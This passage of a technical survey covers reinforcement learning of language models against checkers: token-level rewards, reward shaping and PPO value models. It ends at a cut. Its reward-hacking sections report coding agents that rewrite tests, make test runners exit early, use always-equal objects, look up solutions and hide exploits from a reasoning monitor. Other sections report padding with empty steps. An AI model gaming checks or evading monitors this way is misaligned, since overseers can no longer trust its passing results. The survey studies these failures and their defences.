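An experiment with Prolog shows how a model can satisfy an accurate checker and still defeat the checker's purpose. In Prolog, a programmer states facts and rules, and the system derives the consequences. Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025), in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, wanted a model to reason in Prolog so that people could audit each step. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,750 school mathematics problems, running each program and comparing its answer with the correct one.

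One version of the score rewarded correct answers, recognisable Prolog syntax and the required format. Another also rewarded logical structure and similarity to a reference program, and penalised programs that only stated a number. The table gives results for the same prompt. A program counts as structured if it defines at least one rule or fact besides the final answer and contains at least one arithmetic constraint.

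| Score | Tries | Correct | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, syntax and format | 1 | 85.33% | 1.07% |
| With structure and similarity | 1 | 64.27% | 66.93% |
| Answer, syntax and format | Up to 20 | 89.87% | 1.60% |
| With structure and similarity | Up to 20 | 83.73% | 89.60% |

With the simpler score, the generator reasoned in ordinary language and used Prolog only for the last calculation. Asked how many pencils are usable in 12 boxes of 8 if 5 are broken, it would work out in words that there are 96 pencils and then write a program to compute 96 − 5. The answer is right, but the program contains almost nothing to audit.

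Mellgren and colleagues call this reward hacking. No wrong answer was accepted, and the simpler score gives the better model for a user who only wants answers. The failure is that the score did not depend on where the reasoning took place. Rewarding structure fixed this but lowered accuracy by 6 points with repeated tries and by 21 points with one.

The prompt mattered as much as the score. When the prompt used by Mellgren and colleagues required every number to appear as a named fact, 94.67% of programs were structured even with the simpler score, but accuracy with repeated tries fell to 66.93%.

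### How coding agents game their tests

Coding agents edit files and run commands over many steps, which gives them more ways to pass a test without writing a correct program. An agent can rewrite the test or make the test runner exit early and report success. It can also define an object that counts as equal to everything, so it matches any expected answer.

The Qwen Team documented this in their own training. They build tasks from changes that programmers made to real projects on GitHub. The agent sees the project as it was before the change, and passes if its version satisfies the tests that came with the real fix. The team had already removed later project history, which could reveal the fix, and had cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it. They then reviewed what a Qwen-Turbo model did during its attempts:

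| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 59.99% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Tampering with the test system | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.32% | 72.34% |

Attempts that involved finding the solution passed more often than average, and those that involved tampering passed less often. But an agent may tamper mainly on tasks it can't solve, so the low pass rate doesn't show that tampering is useless.

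The team added two defences. A judge model explores each task before training and removes those whose instructions are unclear or don't match the tests. A monitor then checks the agent's whole sequence of actions for illegitimate behaviour. With both in place, the rate of passes by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56% on three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, while the rate of honest passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both are shares of all tasks, the total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so judging by that number alone would have favoured the model trained without the defences. These results concern reinforcement learning at scale, not PPO in particular.

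### Closing the loopholes

Many exploits depend on the agent and the checker sharing an environment, so developers separate them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing each submission in a fresh environment, so changes the agent made to its own environment can't affect the test. A judge model also inspects submissions that pass, and those it classifies as hacks score zero.

Closing other loopholes requires changing the tests themselves. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, includes a checker for Lua interpreters. Some of the checker's test programs are supposed to stop with an error, because otherwise an interpreter that ignored every error would pass. For tasks that reward speed, the benchmark measures correctness and speed on different inputs, so a program can't store its answers during one check and return them instantly in the other.

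Developers can look for such flaws before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the checker, or testing it with large numbers of automatically generated submissions. But the model keeps changing during training, and some exploits appear only after many updates.

Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, therefore repair the checker while training continues. When a passing submission looks suspicious, for example because it read a file of expected outputs, it keeps its score. A separate model writes a patch for the checker, which takes effect only if it meets three conditions:

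1. The task description and the existing tests stay intact.
2. The suspicious submission now fails.
3. The reference solution and earlier honest solutions still pass.

The last two conditions protect against false alarms. If the suspicious submission is actually correct, a patch that makes it fail should also make other correct solutions fail, in which case the system rejects the patch. This works only if correct solutions behave alike under the tests.

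Lu and colleagues compared this with other defences, using GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on 256 projects with eight families of planted flaws. They then tested the models on new tasks whose checkers they had not repaired:

| Defence | Exploits during training | Exploits on new tasks | New tasks honestly solved within 8 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.90% | 83.02% | 21.67% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 30.50% | 79.38% | 22.50% |
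| Penalty from a model that reads the agent's reasoning | 39.55% | 86.88% | 24.17% |
| Removing exploited tasks | 44.62% | 89.38% | 21.67% |
| Penalty based on running the code | 0.14% | 0.00% | 38.33% |
| Ignoring flagged submissions | 0.23% | 0.10% | 40.00% |
| Repairing the checker | 0.06% | 0.00% | 46.67% |

Before this training, the model solved 24.17% of the new tasks within eight tries, so 160 updates against a faulty checker taught it only to cheat. Penalising suspicious reasoning didn't help because the agent learned to give innocent explanations. After step 67, the monitor caught fewer than 1% of exploits. Removing exploited tasks left only 5 of the 256 tasks by step 55.

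The last three defences all detect exploits by running the code, and all three nearly eliminated cheating. Most of the improvement therefore came from reliable detection. Repair added another 7 or 8 points, a statistically significant but uncertain gain on 120 tasks. Lu and colleagues had included 3,000 examples of cheating in the model's initial supervised training. The experiment therefore shows how well the defences work once an agent knows how to cheat, but gives little evidence of how often an agent would start cheating on its own.

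Incomplete tests are harder to repair than an open file, because someone has to know what the missing tests should expect. They are also common. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 solutions from the data used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Of these, 19.4% passed their tests but behaved differently from the real fix in a situation that the problem report described. When a language model wrote the missing tests, 61.9% of them failed on the correct solution, so adding them unchecked would have caused correct programs to be rejected.

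## Does feedback on individual tokens help when success is rare?

A checker that never makes a mistake still teaches very little if nearly every answer fails. Suppose a generator solves a problem once in 1,000 tries. The chance that a batch of 64 answers includes at least one success is

1 − 0.999⁶⁴ ≈ 0.062

so about 94% of batches contain only failures. Even a batch of 512, the size Huang and colleagues used for summaries, has no success 60% of the time.

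When every answer scores 0, the scores don't distinguish better answers from worse ones, so GRPO gets no gradient from them. PPO still updates the generator, but without a KL penalty the advantages consist entirely of the value model's prediction errors. Whitening then scales these errors up to the usual size, even if the predictions differ by only a thousandth of a point.

When only one answer in a batch of 64 succeeds, its tokens can all get the same credit, whether or not they mattered. If the answers are equally long, the value model predicts the same number everywhere and λ is 1, whitening gives each of those tokens an advantage of √63, or about 7.9, and every other token in the batch −0.13. On average, the generator has to write another 1,000 answers, or about 16 batches, before a second success helps to show which tokens in the first one mattered.

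Scoring a program by the share of tests it passes can help, but only if there are several tests. Shojaee and colleagues used APPS, a collection of programming problems in which 2,012 of the 5,000 training problems have only one test (Sakharova, Anand and Mezini, 2025, *Integrating Symbolic Execution into the Fine-Tuning of Code-Generating LLMs*). However, a failed program usually has some correct lines, and a compiler can often identify them.

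### From an error report to token rewards

Jha, Jana and colleagues (2024), in *RLSF*, use such reports to reward individual tokens. Their method, Reinforcement Learning via Symbolic Feedback, repeats these steps:

1. The generator writes an answer in a formal language, such as C++ or a notation for molecules.
2. A symbolic tool checks the answer and reports where the errors are.
3. The training program splits the answer into lines, words or characters and matches each error to one of these segments.
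4. Every token gets the reward of the segment it belongs to.
5. PPO updates the generator with this list of rewards.

In their C++ task, the generator translates a line-by-line description of a program into code. Tokens in lines that the compiler marks as faulty get a reward of 0, as does the end-of-text token if the program doesn't compile. All other tokens get 1 + r, where r is the share of tests the program passes, or 0 if it doesn't compile. If one faulty line stops a program from compiling, each token outside that line therefore gets 1, except the end-of-text token. If a program compiles and passes six of eight tests, every token gets 1.75.

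In PPO, a token's reward also affects the advantages of earlier tokens. Suppose the value model expects every remaining token to earn 1, but a line of ten tokens is faulty. The error δ is −1 for each of those ten tokens and 0 for the rest. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the first token of the faulty line has an advantage of −8.0. A token 14 places earlier has −3.9, one 50 places earlier has −0.6, and tokens after the line have 0. Most of the penalty therefore falls on the faulty line and the text just before it.

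That works well for a misspelled name but less well when the compiler reports an undeclared variable, since the missing declaration may belong much earlier in the program.

### Why the C++ result isn't a test of granularity

Jha and colleagues trained three small code models with supervised learning, then continued training them with either a yes-or-no score or token rewards. The table shows the share of programs that passed all their tests, with the share that compiled in brackets.

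| Model | Supervised training | Yes-or-no score | Token rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma-2b | 9.0% (11.3%) | 12.8% (54.9%) | 28.8% (64.0%) |
| Stable Code 3b | 10.0% (12.0%) | 9.2% (48.4%) | 16.1% (54.3%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3b | 1.6% (2.2%) | 3.9% (20.0%) | 14.5% (38.9%) |

CodeGemma with token rewards also beat GPT-3.5, which solved 21.0% without extra training. Jha and colleagues attribute the improvement to token-level feedback, but the token rewards included test results, while the yes-or-no score depended only on whether the program compiled.

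This difference probably explains much of the gain. Of the CodeGemma programs that compiled, 80% passed all their tests after supervised training, 23% after training with the yes-or-no score, and 45% after training with token rewards. Adding the test results to a single score for the whole program might have helped as well.

The compile rates are a better guide, because both kinds of training reward compiling. Token rewards raised them by 6 to 19 percentage points more than the yes-or-no score did. Some of this gain may still come from the test results, since a program has to compile before it can pass any tests. A fair comparison would use the compiler report and the test results in both runs, combined into one score in the first and divided among tokens in the second.

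### Chemistry and the Game of 24

The chemistry experiments are a closer comparison, because the yes-or-no score and the token rewards were based on the same requirements. The generator wrote molecules as strings of characters, and the chemistry program RDKit checked for errors such as unclosed rings or atoms with too many bonds. Where possible, the penalty applied only to the character at fault.

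Some requirements came from the task. When predicting the product of a reaction, the generator lost reward for any atom that wasn't in the starting materials. When predicting the starting materials from a product, it lost the reward for the whole answer if an atom was missing. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the reference.

| Model and task | Supervised training | Yes-or-no score | Token rewards |
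|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, molecule from a description | 1.1% | 4.0% | 13.6% |
| Mistral-7B, product of a reaction | 7.2% | 10.4% | 21.3% |
| Mistral-7B, starting materials | 23.3% | 28.5% | 32.1% |
| Galactica-1.3b, molecule from a description | 0.5% | 2.7% | 8.5% |
| Galactica-1.3b, product of a reaction | 8.0% | 11.7% | 19.8% |
| Galactica-1.3b, starting materials | 22.3% | 26.1% | 34.5% |

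Token rewards did better in all six comparisons, but pinpointing errors may not be the reason. For Galactica, the gain was about as large on starting materials, where a missing atom removed the reward for the whole answer, as on reaction products, where the penalty applied to individual atoms.

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Jha and colleagues had the models propose several next steps at a time, kept the five most promising, and repeated this until the game ended. An algebra system checked the proposals during training. Gemma-2b won 2% of 100 test games before training, 1% after training with a yes-or-no score, and 17% after training with token rewards. Llama2-7b won 1%, 1% and 26%.

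Of these results, this one best fits the idea that token feedback helps when success is rare. One wrong equation makes a whole list of proposals incorrect, so a yes-or-no score was probably 0 most of the time. Token rewards could still reinforce the correct equations in the list. GPT-4 won 69% with the same search method, so the trained models were still far from the best result. Jha and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between runs.

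### Rewards for each step of a proof

Proof checkers allow a cleaner test. A proof in Lean is a sequence of commands called tactics, and Lean reports which ones fail. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) compared GRPO with a reward only for the final verdict to GRPO with an added reward for each tactic. In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error got −0.05, and the failing tactic and each one after it got −0.1. In a successful proof, every tactic got 1.

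The table shows how many problems two 7-billion-parameter models solved within 32 tries on two collections, MiniF2F and ProofNet.

| Model and test | GRPO, verdict only | GRPO, verdict and tactics |
|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, MiniF2F | 55.7% | 57.1% |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 17.4% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover, MiniF2F | 55.3% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek-Prover, ProofNet | 16.8% | 17.6% |

The gains are consistent but small, and several are close to the variation that Kim and Yun report between measurements. These models already solved many of the problems, so the experiment gives little evidence about what happens when success is very rare. When all the proofs for a problem fail, the method still separates valid tactics from invalid ones, but it makes both less likely because both rewards are negative.

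One failed proof shows a limit of this kind of feedback. The generator substituted a few values into an equation about an unknown function, then called a tactic that handles only simple arithmetic. Lean reported an error at the last tactic. The earlier tactics were valid but useless, and the method gave them the milder penalty for correct steps.

Rewarding only the first token of each tactic, which usually names the tactic, worked better than rewarding all its tokens. STP-Lean solved 59.2% of MiniF2F problems within 64 tries when only the first token was rewarded, and 57.8% when all were.

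*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) measures separately how much a model gains from more information and from feedback on individual tokens. Its method, SDPO, shows the model its error messages and failed tests, then recalculates the probability of each token it wrote. If a token's probability falls, training makes the model less likely to write it. On 131 competition programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO still beat GRPO when the researchers averaged its token advantages into one number per program, so the extra information helped even without token-level feedback. Keeping a separate advantage for each token improved the results further. With the weaker Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, SDPO did worse than GRPO.

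Finer feedback isn't always better. In their PPO experiments on code, Gehring and colleagues gave every token in a response the same advantage because this worked best in early trials. *AIProver* (2026) adapts RLSF to agents that write Lean over many steps, but it trains them with GRPO and scores only the finished file, partly on its meaning and the proof's length.

### Longer answers can earn more

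Rewarding every valid token can favour longer programs, even when they are broken. Suppose a broken C++ program has 100 tokens, of which 90 are in valid lines, and a perfect program has 40. Leaving out the end-of-text token, the RLSF rewards add up to 90 for the broken program and 40 × 2 = 80 for the perfect one. If PPO maximises this sum, it favours the broken program. The generator could also add valid lines that do nothing, which the compiler would correctly accept.

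Averaging the rewards would give 0.9 for the broken program and 2 for the perfect one, but padding a broken program with valid tokens would still raise its average. With ten faulty tokens, a 20-token program averages 0.5 and a 100-token program averages 0.9.

It is unclear whether this affected the RLSF results. Jha and colleagues changed Hugging Face's TRL library to accept a reward for each token, but they don't report the discount factor, whether they normalised the rewards, or how long the programs became. Their C++ task leaves less room for padding than most, because the description specifies the program line by line.

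A similar incentive did harm PPO training in Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on competition mathematics with a reward for the correct answer and a learned reward for each step of the solution. The model began to add empty steps such as "Step ready", which received a reward of 0.12. One solution accumulated a total of 146 this way. Accuracy ended lower than with the answer reward alone.

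Gao, Xu and colleagues tried two remedies, and both made training stable. One subtracts a threshold from each step's reward and caps the result at 0, so an extra step can never increase the total reward. The other uses the difference between the rewards of neighbouring steps, which keeps the total from growing with the number of steps.

Another option is to give each token only its own reward. Kim and Yun did this for tactics, and it worked better than adding up the later rewards. But a token can be harmless in itself and still lead to a bad continuation. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that purely local credit can produce a worse generator even with only two steps. Kim and Yun reduced this risk by also giving every token credit for the final verdict.

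### A system that combines several rewards

*Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues, 2026) uses PPO with token rewards from several tools. A grammar checker flags invalid tokens, a style checker flags suspicious code, and a third measure compares the program's data flow with that of a reference solution. Each of these has a weight of 0.1, and the unit tests have a weight of 0.7.

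After Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B was trained on 5,000 programming tasks, its first-try success rate on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, rose from 46.0% to 65.3%. On a version of MBPP with more tests, it rose from 41.3% to 55.6%.

For robot programs, a simulator replaced the unit tests and the data-flow measure. The table shows how the model did on 80 tasks.

| Outcome | Before training | After training |
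|---|---|---|
| Python error | 77 | 11 |
| Impossible action in the simulator | 3 | 28 |
| Ran but didn't complete the task | 0 | 27 |
| Solved | 0 | 14 |

The model improved from solving no tasks to solving 14, though an untrained 7-billion-parameter model of the same family solved 30. The results don't show that token rewards caused the improvement, because Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues compared the model only with its untrained version, not with PPO that gave the same rewards at the end. They say that such comparisons are still needed, and they also list length bias as a problem for future work.

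Most of the reward in the Python experiment wasn't specific to individual tokens. Unit tests don't show which token caused a failure, so the system spreads their result evenly over the code. This can make credit assignment worse, because PPO credits a token only with rewards that arrive at that token or later. If the last 10 tokens of a 100-token program decide whether it passes, 90% of the evenly spread score arrives before them, and PPO credits them with at most a tenth of the difference they made. The test results in RLSF's token rewards have the same problem.

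### Extra rewards that don't change the goal

Potential-based shaping is a way to add rewards along the way without changing which generator is best. Ng and colleagues proved the result in 1999. A developer chooses a potential Φ, a number that estimates how promising an unfinished text is, and adds this to the reward for each token:

γΦ(text after the token) − Φ(text before the token)

With γ = 1, the potentials in the middle cancel when the extra rewards are added up, leaving Φ(finished text) − Φ(prompt). If every finished text has a potential of 0, all answers to a prompt get the same extra reward, −Φ(prompt), so their ranking and the best generator under the KL penalty stay the same.

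Applied to the C++ example, Φ could be the number of tokens so far in valid lines. Each valid token would then earn 1, as in RLSF, but the potential would fall to 0 at the end and take the whole amount back. With the pass rate as the final score, the totals change as follows:

| Program | RLSF rewards, added up | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Broken, 90 of 100 tokens in valid lines | 90 | 90 − 90 + 0 = 0 |
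| Perfect, 40 tokens | 80 | 40 − 40 + 1 = 1 |

The guarantee requires the shaping term to use the same discount factor as the other rewards and the final potential to be 0, according to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026). The potential can depend on everything written so far, but not on what comes later. A compiler's report on the finished program can break this condition, because a missing bracket near the end may change which earlier lines count as valid. *Length Value Model* (2026) notes that the usual guarantee doesn't directly cover a potential that changes during training. Later work extended it to some changing potentials, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026).

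Ordinary bonuses have no such protection. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus for every step can favour longer attempts, and that even a one-time bonus can change which attempt is best. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves that rewarding particular action patterns can change the optimum. Its experiments use only a final score.

For any single proof, Kim and Yun's tactic rewards can be written as differences in potential. But the starting point's potential then depends on how that proof turns out, so the rewards don't cancel equally across proofs. They acknowledge that their method has no formal guarantee.

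Shaping does not change the goal, even when the potential is a poor guide, but it may not speed up learning much. PPO already does something similar, because its error δ is the reward plus a shaping term that uses the value model's prediction as the potential. A hand-written potential therefore helps most when the value model's predictions are still bad, as they are early in training with a checker.

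### When no answer succeeds

Some dense rewards are only dense if the generator sometimes succeeds. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this on a path-finding puzzle. A central point has ten branches, each ten points long, and the model has to give the path to a given end point. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never found the correct path.

Training with Dr. GRPO on the final answer failed, as expected. VinePPO, which scores each step by how much it changes the success rate of new attempts that continue from that point, also failed. When every continuation fails, the success rate is 0 before and after each step, so every step gets an advantage of 0. A method that encourages varied answers didn't help either.

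Prakash and Buvanesh then measured progress with other models, which could solve the puzzle 65% or 85% of the time. With these models, 50% to 60% of the steps had a non-zero advantage, but the generator still never solved the puzzle and often repeated the same characters until it ran out of space. They suspect that these models were too different from the generator. A compiler avoids part of this problem because it can find valid lines in a program that fails, but it doesn't show whether those lines bring the program closer to a solution.

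Adding easier puzzles worked, without changing the final score or the algorithm. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, a group of five answers contains at least one success 67% of the time, compared with 0.5% at a success rate of 1 in 1,000. When trained on an equal mix of the hard puzzle and one with five branches of five points each, Dr. GRPO reached about 85% on the hard one.

Adding easier puzzles helped only if the model learned something useful from them. With puzzles of two branches of five points, it learned to try only two branches. With five branches of two points, it learned to look up the answer directly and never to go back and try another branch. The model didn't learn to solve the hard puzzle from either mixture. It did when trained on all the difficulties together, with no need to choose the right difficulty or put the puzzles in order, but the starting model still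 had to solve some of them on its own.

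## Can PPO's value model tell which tokens mattered?

When a checker gives only one score at the end, PPO can still get token-level feedback from its value model. The value model learns from the same scores as the generator, so it needs no compiler report or extra labels. But its predictions are often too inaccurate to separate good steps from bad ones, and many developers have stopped using it.

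### What the value model should learn

Suppose the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, there is no KL penalty, and γ and λ are both 1. The value model's training target at every token in an answer is then that answer's final score. The same beginning can sometimes lead to a right answer and sometimes to a wrong one. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is the average score of the answers that share that beginning, which is the probability that the generator will succeed from that point.

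With these settings, a token's advantage is the final score minus the value before it. The score is the same throughout the answer, so

Aₜ − Aₜ₊₁ = Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

Only a change in value can give two neighbouring tokens different credit.

A solution's chance of success might start at 50%, rise to 80% after a good step and fall to 20% after a mistake. If the final answer is wrong, the advantages are 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 for the good step, 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 for the mistake and 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 for whatever comes next. PPO therefore discourages the good step in this sample, though less than the mistake. Over many samples, PPO encourages the good step, because 80% of the answers that contain it succeed and its average advantage is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

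If the value model predicts 0.5 everywhere, all three steps get an advantage of −0.5. The average update is still correct, since at λ = 1 the value model is only a baseline, but it takes many more samples to identify which step was the mistake.

### Predicted changes against sampled ones

One can estimate the true value of an unfinished text by letting the generator finish it many times and counting the successes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *TPPO* for Qwen3-8B-Base, which they trained with PPO on mathematics problems. At five points in training, they took eight answers to each of 64 problems and cut each answer off at nine places, from 10% to 90% of its length. The generator wrote 128 continuations from each cutoff. They then checked whether the value model's prediction and the sampled estimate moved in the same direction from each cutoff to the next.

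The value model's prediction and the sampled chance of success moved in the same direction 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, while guessing would give about 50%. In one answer, the generator went from a correct statement about sin²x to the false claim that the only solution is x = 0. The sampled chance of success fell by 0.992, but the value model's prediction rose by 0.036.

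The sampled estimates are noisy too, and many of the changes are small. Random noise pulls the match rate towards 50%, so it could make the value model look less accurate than it is, but it can't explain a rate below 50%. The test covers stretches of about a tenth of an answer, so it doesn't show how well the value model does on single tokens.

### Difficulty is easier to predict than progress

Value models do much better on other measurements. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter value model on about 560,000 checked answers, then tested it on the beginnings of 1,024 new answers to 128 problems. The table gives the probability that the model assigned a higher value to a beginning that led to a right answer than to one that led to a wrong answer, so 0.5 is chance.

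| Tokens shown | Any two answers | Two answers to the same problem |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.958 | 0.526 |
| 1,024 | 0.967 | 0.600 |
| 2,048 | 0.967 | 0.647 |
| 3,072 | 0.969 | 0.735 |
| 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.836 |

After 256 tokens the value model predicts success very well, but almost entirely because it recognises which problems are hard. It can hardly tell two attempts at the same problem apart until they are thousands of tokens long. Its score for telling them apart was 0.844 among attempts that had not reached an answer after 4,096 tokens, so the later improvement is not only due to completed answers.

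Even a perfect value model might rank attempts near chance at 256 tokens, because two attempts that have only restated the problem may have the same true probability of success. *TPPO* avoids this problem by using continuations to measure those probabilities directly.

An estimate of a problem's difficulty is a good baseline, but it doesn't show which tokens mattered. GRPO gets the same information from the average reward across its group of responses.

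### λ, pretraining and answer length

Some value models do badly because of how developers set them up. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that PPO failed on competition mathematics with two common choices, λ = 0.95 and a value model that started as a copy of a reward model. Soon after training started, the answers became much shorter and accuracy fell.

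They blame the shortening on the copied reward model, which gives lower scores to less complete texts. If a value model gave the outputs from Huang and colleagues' example, it would predict −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the last. For a wrong answer with a score of 0, the advantages at λ = 1 would then be 4.87 at the first token and −0.65 at the last. PPO would make early tokens more likely and late ones less likely, regardless of what they contributed.

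The other problem is that setting λ to 0.95 weakens the final score's effect on early tokens when training both the generator and the value model. When λ is below 1, the value model is trained largely to match its own later predictions, so its errors feed back into its training.

Yuan and colleagues' method, VC-PPO, changes PPO in two ways. It trains the value model alone on answers from a fixed generator until the value model's error stops falling, and it uses λ = 1 for the value model's targets while keeping 0.95 for the generator's advantages. These changes raised accuracy on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 5.6% to 49.0%, though most of that gap is due to how badly the original settings failed.

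Yuan and colleagues argue that using different values of λ adds no bias to the generator's updates, but this holds only if the value model is accurate. With λ = 0.95, the advantages still depend on the value model's predictions at later tokens, so errors in those predictions bias the advantages.

*VAPO* (2025) uses VC-PPO's changes, adds several others, and sets the generator's λ according to the length of the answer. The rule, λ = 1 − 1/(0.2 × length), gives 0.95 for 100 tokens and 0.9994 for 8,000. The error at the last token therefore reaches the first token with a weight of about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, however long the answer is.

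The length rule made little difference in a matched comparison. In *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared it with λ = 1 by training Qwen3-8B-Base with each. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 38.89% with the length rule and 38.76% with λ = 1.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* that PPO can do without most of these additions. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters using λ = 1, no KL penalty, and a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. The value model started from the same base model as the generator, with a randomly initialized output layer and no pretraining of its own. Accuracy and answer length both kept rising.

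Several things may have made up for the missing pretraining. The value model wasn't copied from a reward model, and it got 12 updates for every update to the generator. Each batch was also very large, with 64 answers to each of 128 problems.

The 32-billion-parameter model beat DeepSeek's R1-Zero version of the same base model in a tenth of the training steps. DeepSeek had used GRPO, but the training data and other settings also differed, so this isn't a fair comparison of PPO and GRPO. The result also doesn't show that the value model found the important tokens, because at λ = 1, PPO can do well with a value model that has learned only how hard each problem is.

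Gong and colleagues tried to make the value model more useful by using fewer of its predictions. They split each answer wherever the generator wrote a token it had given a probability below 0.2, since such tokens often begin a new step. Errors then lose weight only at these boundaries, instead of at every token. This raised average accuracy to 40.98%, about 2 points above ordinary PPO. In early trials, boundaries at regular intervals didn't speed up learning, so their placement matters.

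### Adding up the evidence in log-odds

Wang and colleagues instead changed the form of the prediction. Their method, Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO), uses Bayes' rule to describe how each token should change the chance of success.

Let V be the chance of success before a token a. The chance of success after it is

V′ = P(a | success) × V / P(a)

where P(a | success) is how often the generator writes that token at this point among the continuations that succeed. The chance of failure after the token is

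1 − V′ = P(a | failure) × (1 − V) / P(a)

Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(a):

V′/(1 − V′) = V/(1 − V) × P(a | success)/P(a | failure)

Each token therefore multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of its probability in continuations that succeed to its probability in those that fail. Suppose the chance of success is 50%, and the generator writes a certain token in 2% of the continuations that succeed and 8% of those that fail. The token multiplies the odds by 2/8, so they fall from 1 to 0.25, and the chance of success falls to 20%.

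Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of success at any point equal the log-odds at the start plus one term for each token up to that point. TPPO's value model has this form. It outputs one number per position, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the total, z, into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Training uses only the final scores. It minimises −log V at every position of a right answer and −log(1 − V) at every position of a wrong one. Each token's number affects all later predictions, so its gradient adds up their errors.

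This form and the ordinary one can both represent any sequence of probabilities between 0 and 1, so this form can't express anything the ordinary one can't, but it may make changes in value easier to learn. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that the learned numbers match the true ratios.

The gains in accuracy were large. The table shows average accuracy over seven mathematics tests. Every method used the same training data and eight answers per problem.

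| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.0% | 23.1% |
| PPO | 34.6% | 37.5% |
| VAPO | 32.0% | 37.6% |
| GRPO | 35.4% | 38.5% |
| TPPO | 41.6% | 45.9% |

TPPO beat PPO by 7.0 and 8.4 points. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench was 61.9% before training, 57.6% after training with PPO, and 73.1% after training with TPPO.

The value model itself improved much less. When Wang and colleagues kept the generator fixed and trained both kinds of value model with the same loss, the ordinary model predicted changes with the right sign 50.7% of the time and TPPO's did so 52.7% of the time. Excluding changes smaller than their estimated standard error raised these figures to 51.1% and 53.9%.

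They also report that TPPO's advantages had the right sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's in the later stages of training. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if every value is between 0 and 1, score minus value is positive throughout a right answer and negative throughout a wrong one, whatever the value model has learned. TPPO's values always stay in that range, but in Li and colleagues' experiments, between 4% and 56% of an ordinary value model's final predictions were outside it, depending on the checkpoint.

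A right answer with a predicted value of 1.1 gets an advantage of −0.1, a harmful error unrelated to finding the important token. Avoiding such errors may explain some of TPPO's gain, but probably not all of it, because PPO with the same bounded output and loss did better than ordinary PPO and worse than TPPO. However, TPPO deteriorated early in training when it used squared error. The evidence that TPPO works is therefore stronger than the evidence that it works by giving tokens the right credit.

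### Scoring the whole answer as one action

If the value model can't separate tokens, one option is to treat the complete answer as a single action, as *SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does. Its value model takes only the prompt as input and predicts the chance of success. Every token in the answer gets the same advantage, the score minus that prediction.

Unlike GRPO, SPPO can learn from one answer per prompt.

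In plots for ten random problems, the ordinary value model's predictions for right and wrong answers overlapped until the last few tokens. The group therefore argues that PPO assigns credit by a token's position rather than its contribution. They trained two DeepSeek reasoning models and averaged accuracy over five mathematics tests.

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.96% | 52.49% |
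| PPO | 44.06% | 56.44% |
| GRPO, eight answers per prompt | 47.08% | 57.44% |
| SPPO, one answer per prompt | 48.06% | 58.11% |
| SPPO with a 1.5B value model | not tested | 58.56% |

SPPO scored only slightly higher than GRPO, but it reached GRPO's best accuracy 5.9 times as fast. The smaller value model cut peak memory by 12.8% without lowering accuracy, probably because judging how hard a problem is takes less ability than solving it.

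Even this simpler prediction was only moderately accurate, correlating at 0.64 with the true success rates. The value model predicted about 0.5 for problems that the generator almost never solved. Each failure on such a problem gets an advantage of about −0.5, although the failure was no surprise and there is almost nothing to learn from it.

In the *TPPO* experiments, SPPO scored only slightly higher than PPO when both had eight answers per problem, by 1.0 point on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.5 on the larger one. With one answer per problem, the two were level on Qwen3-8B-Base. Removing the token-level predictions still did not lower scores, as one would expect if those predictions contain little information beyond how hard the problem is.

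### A value model that reasons first

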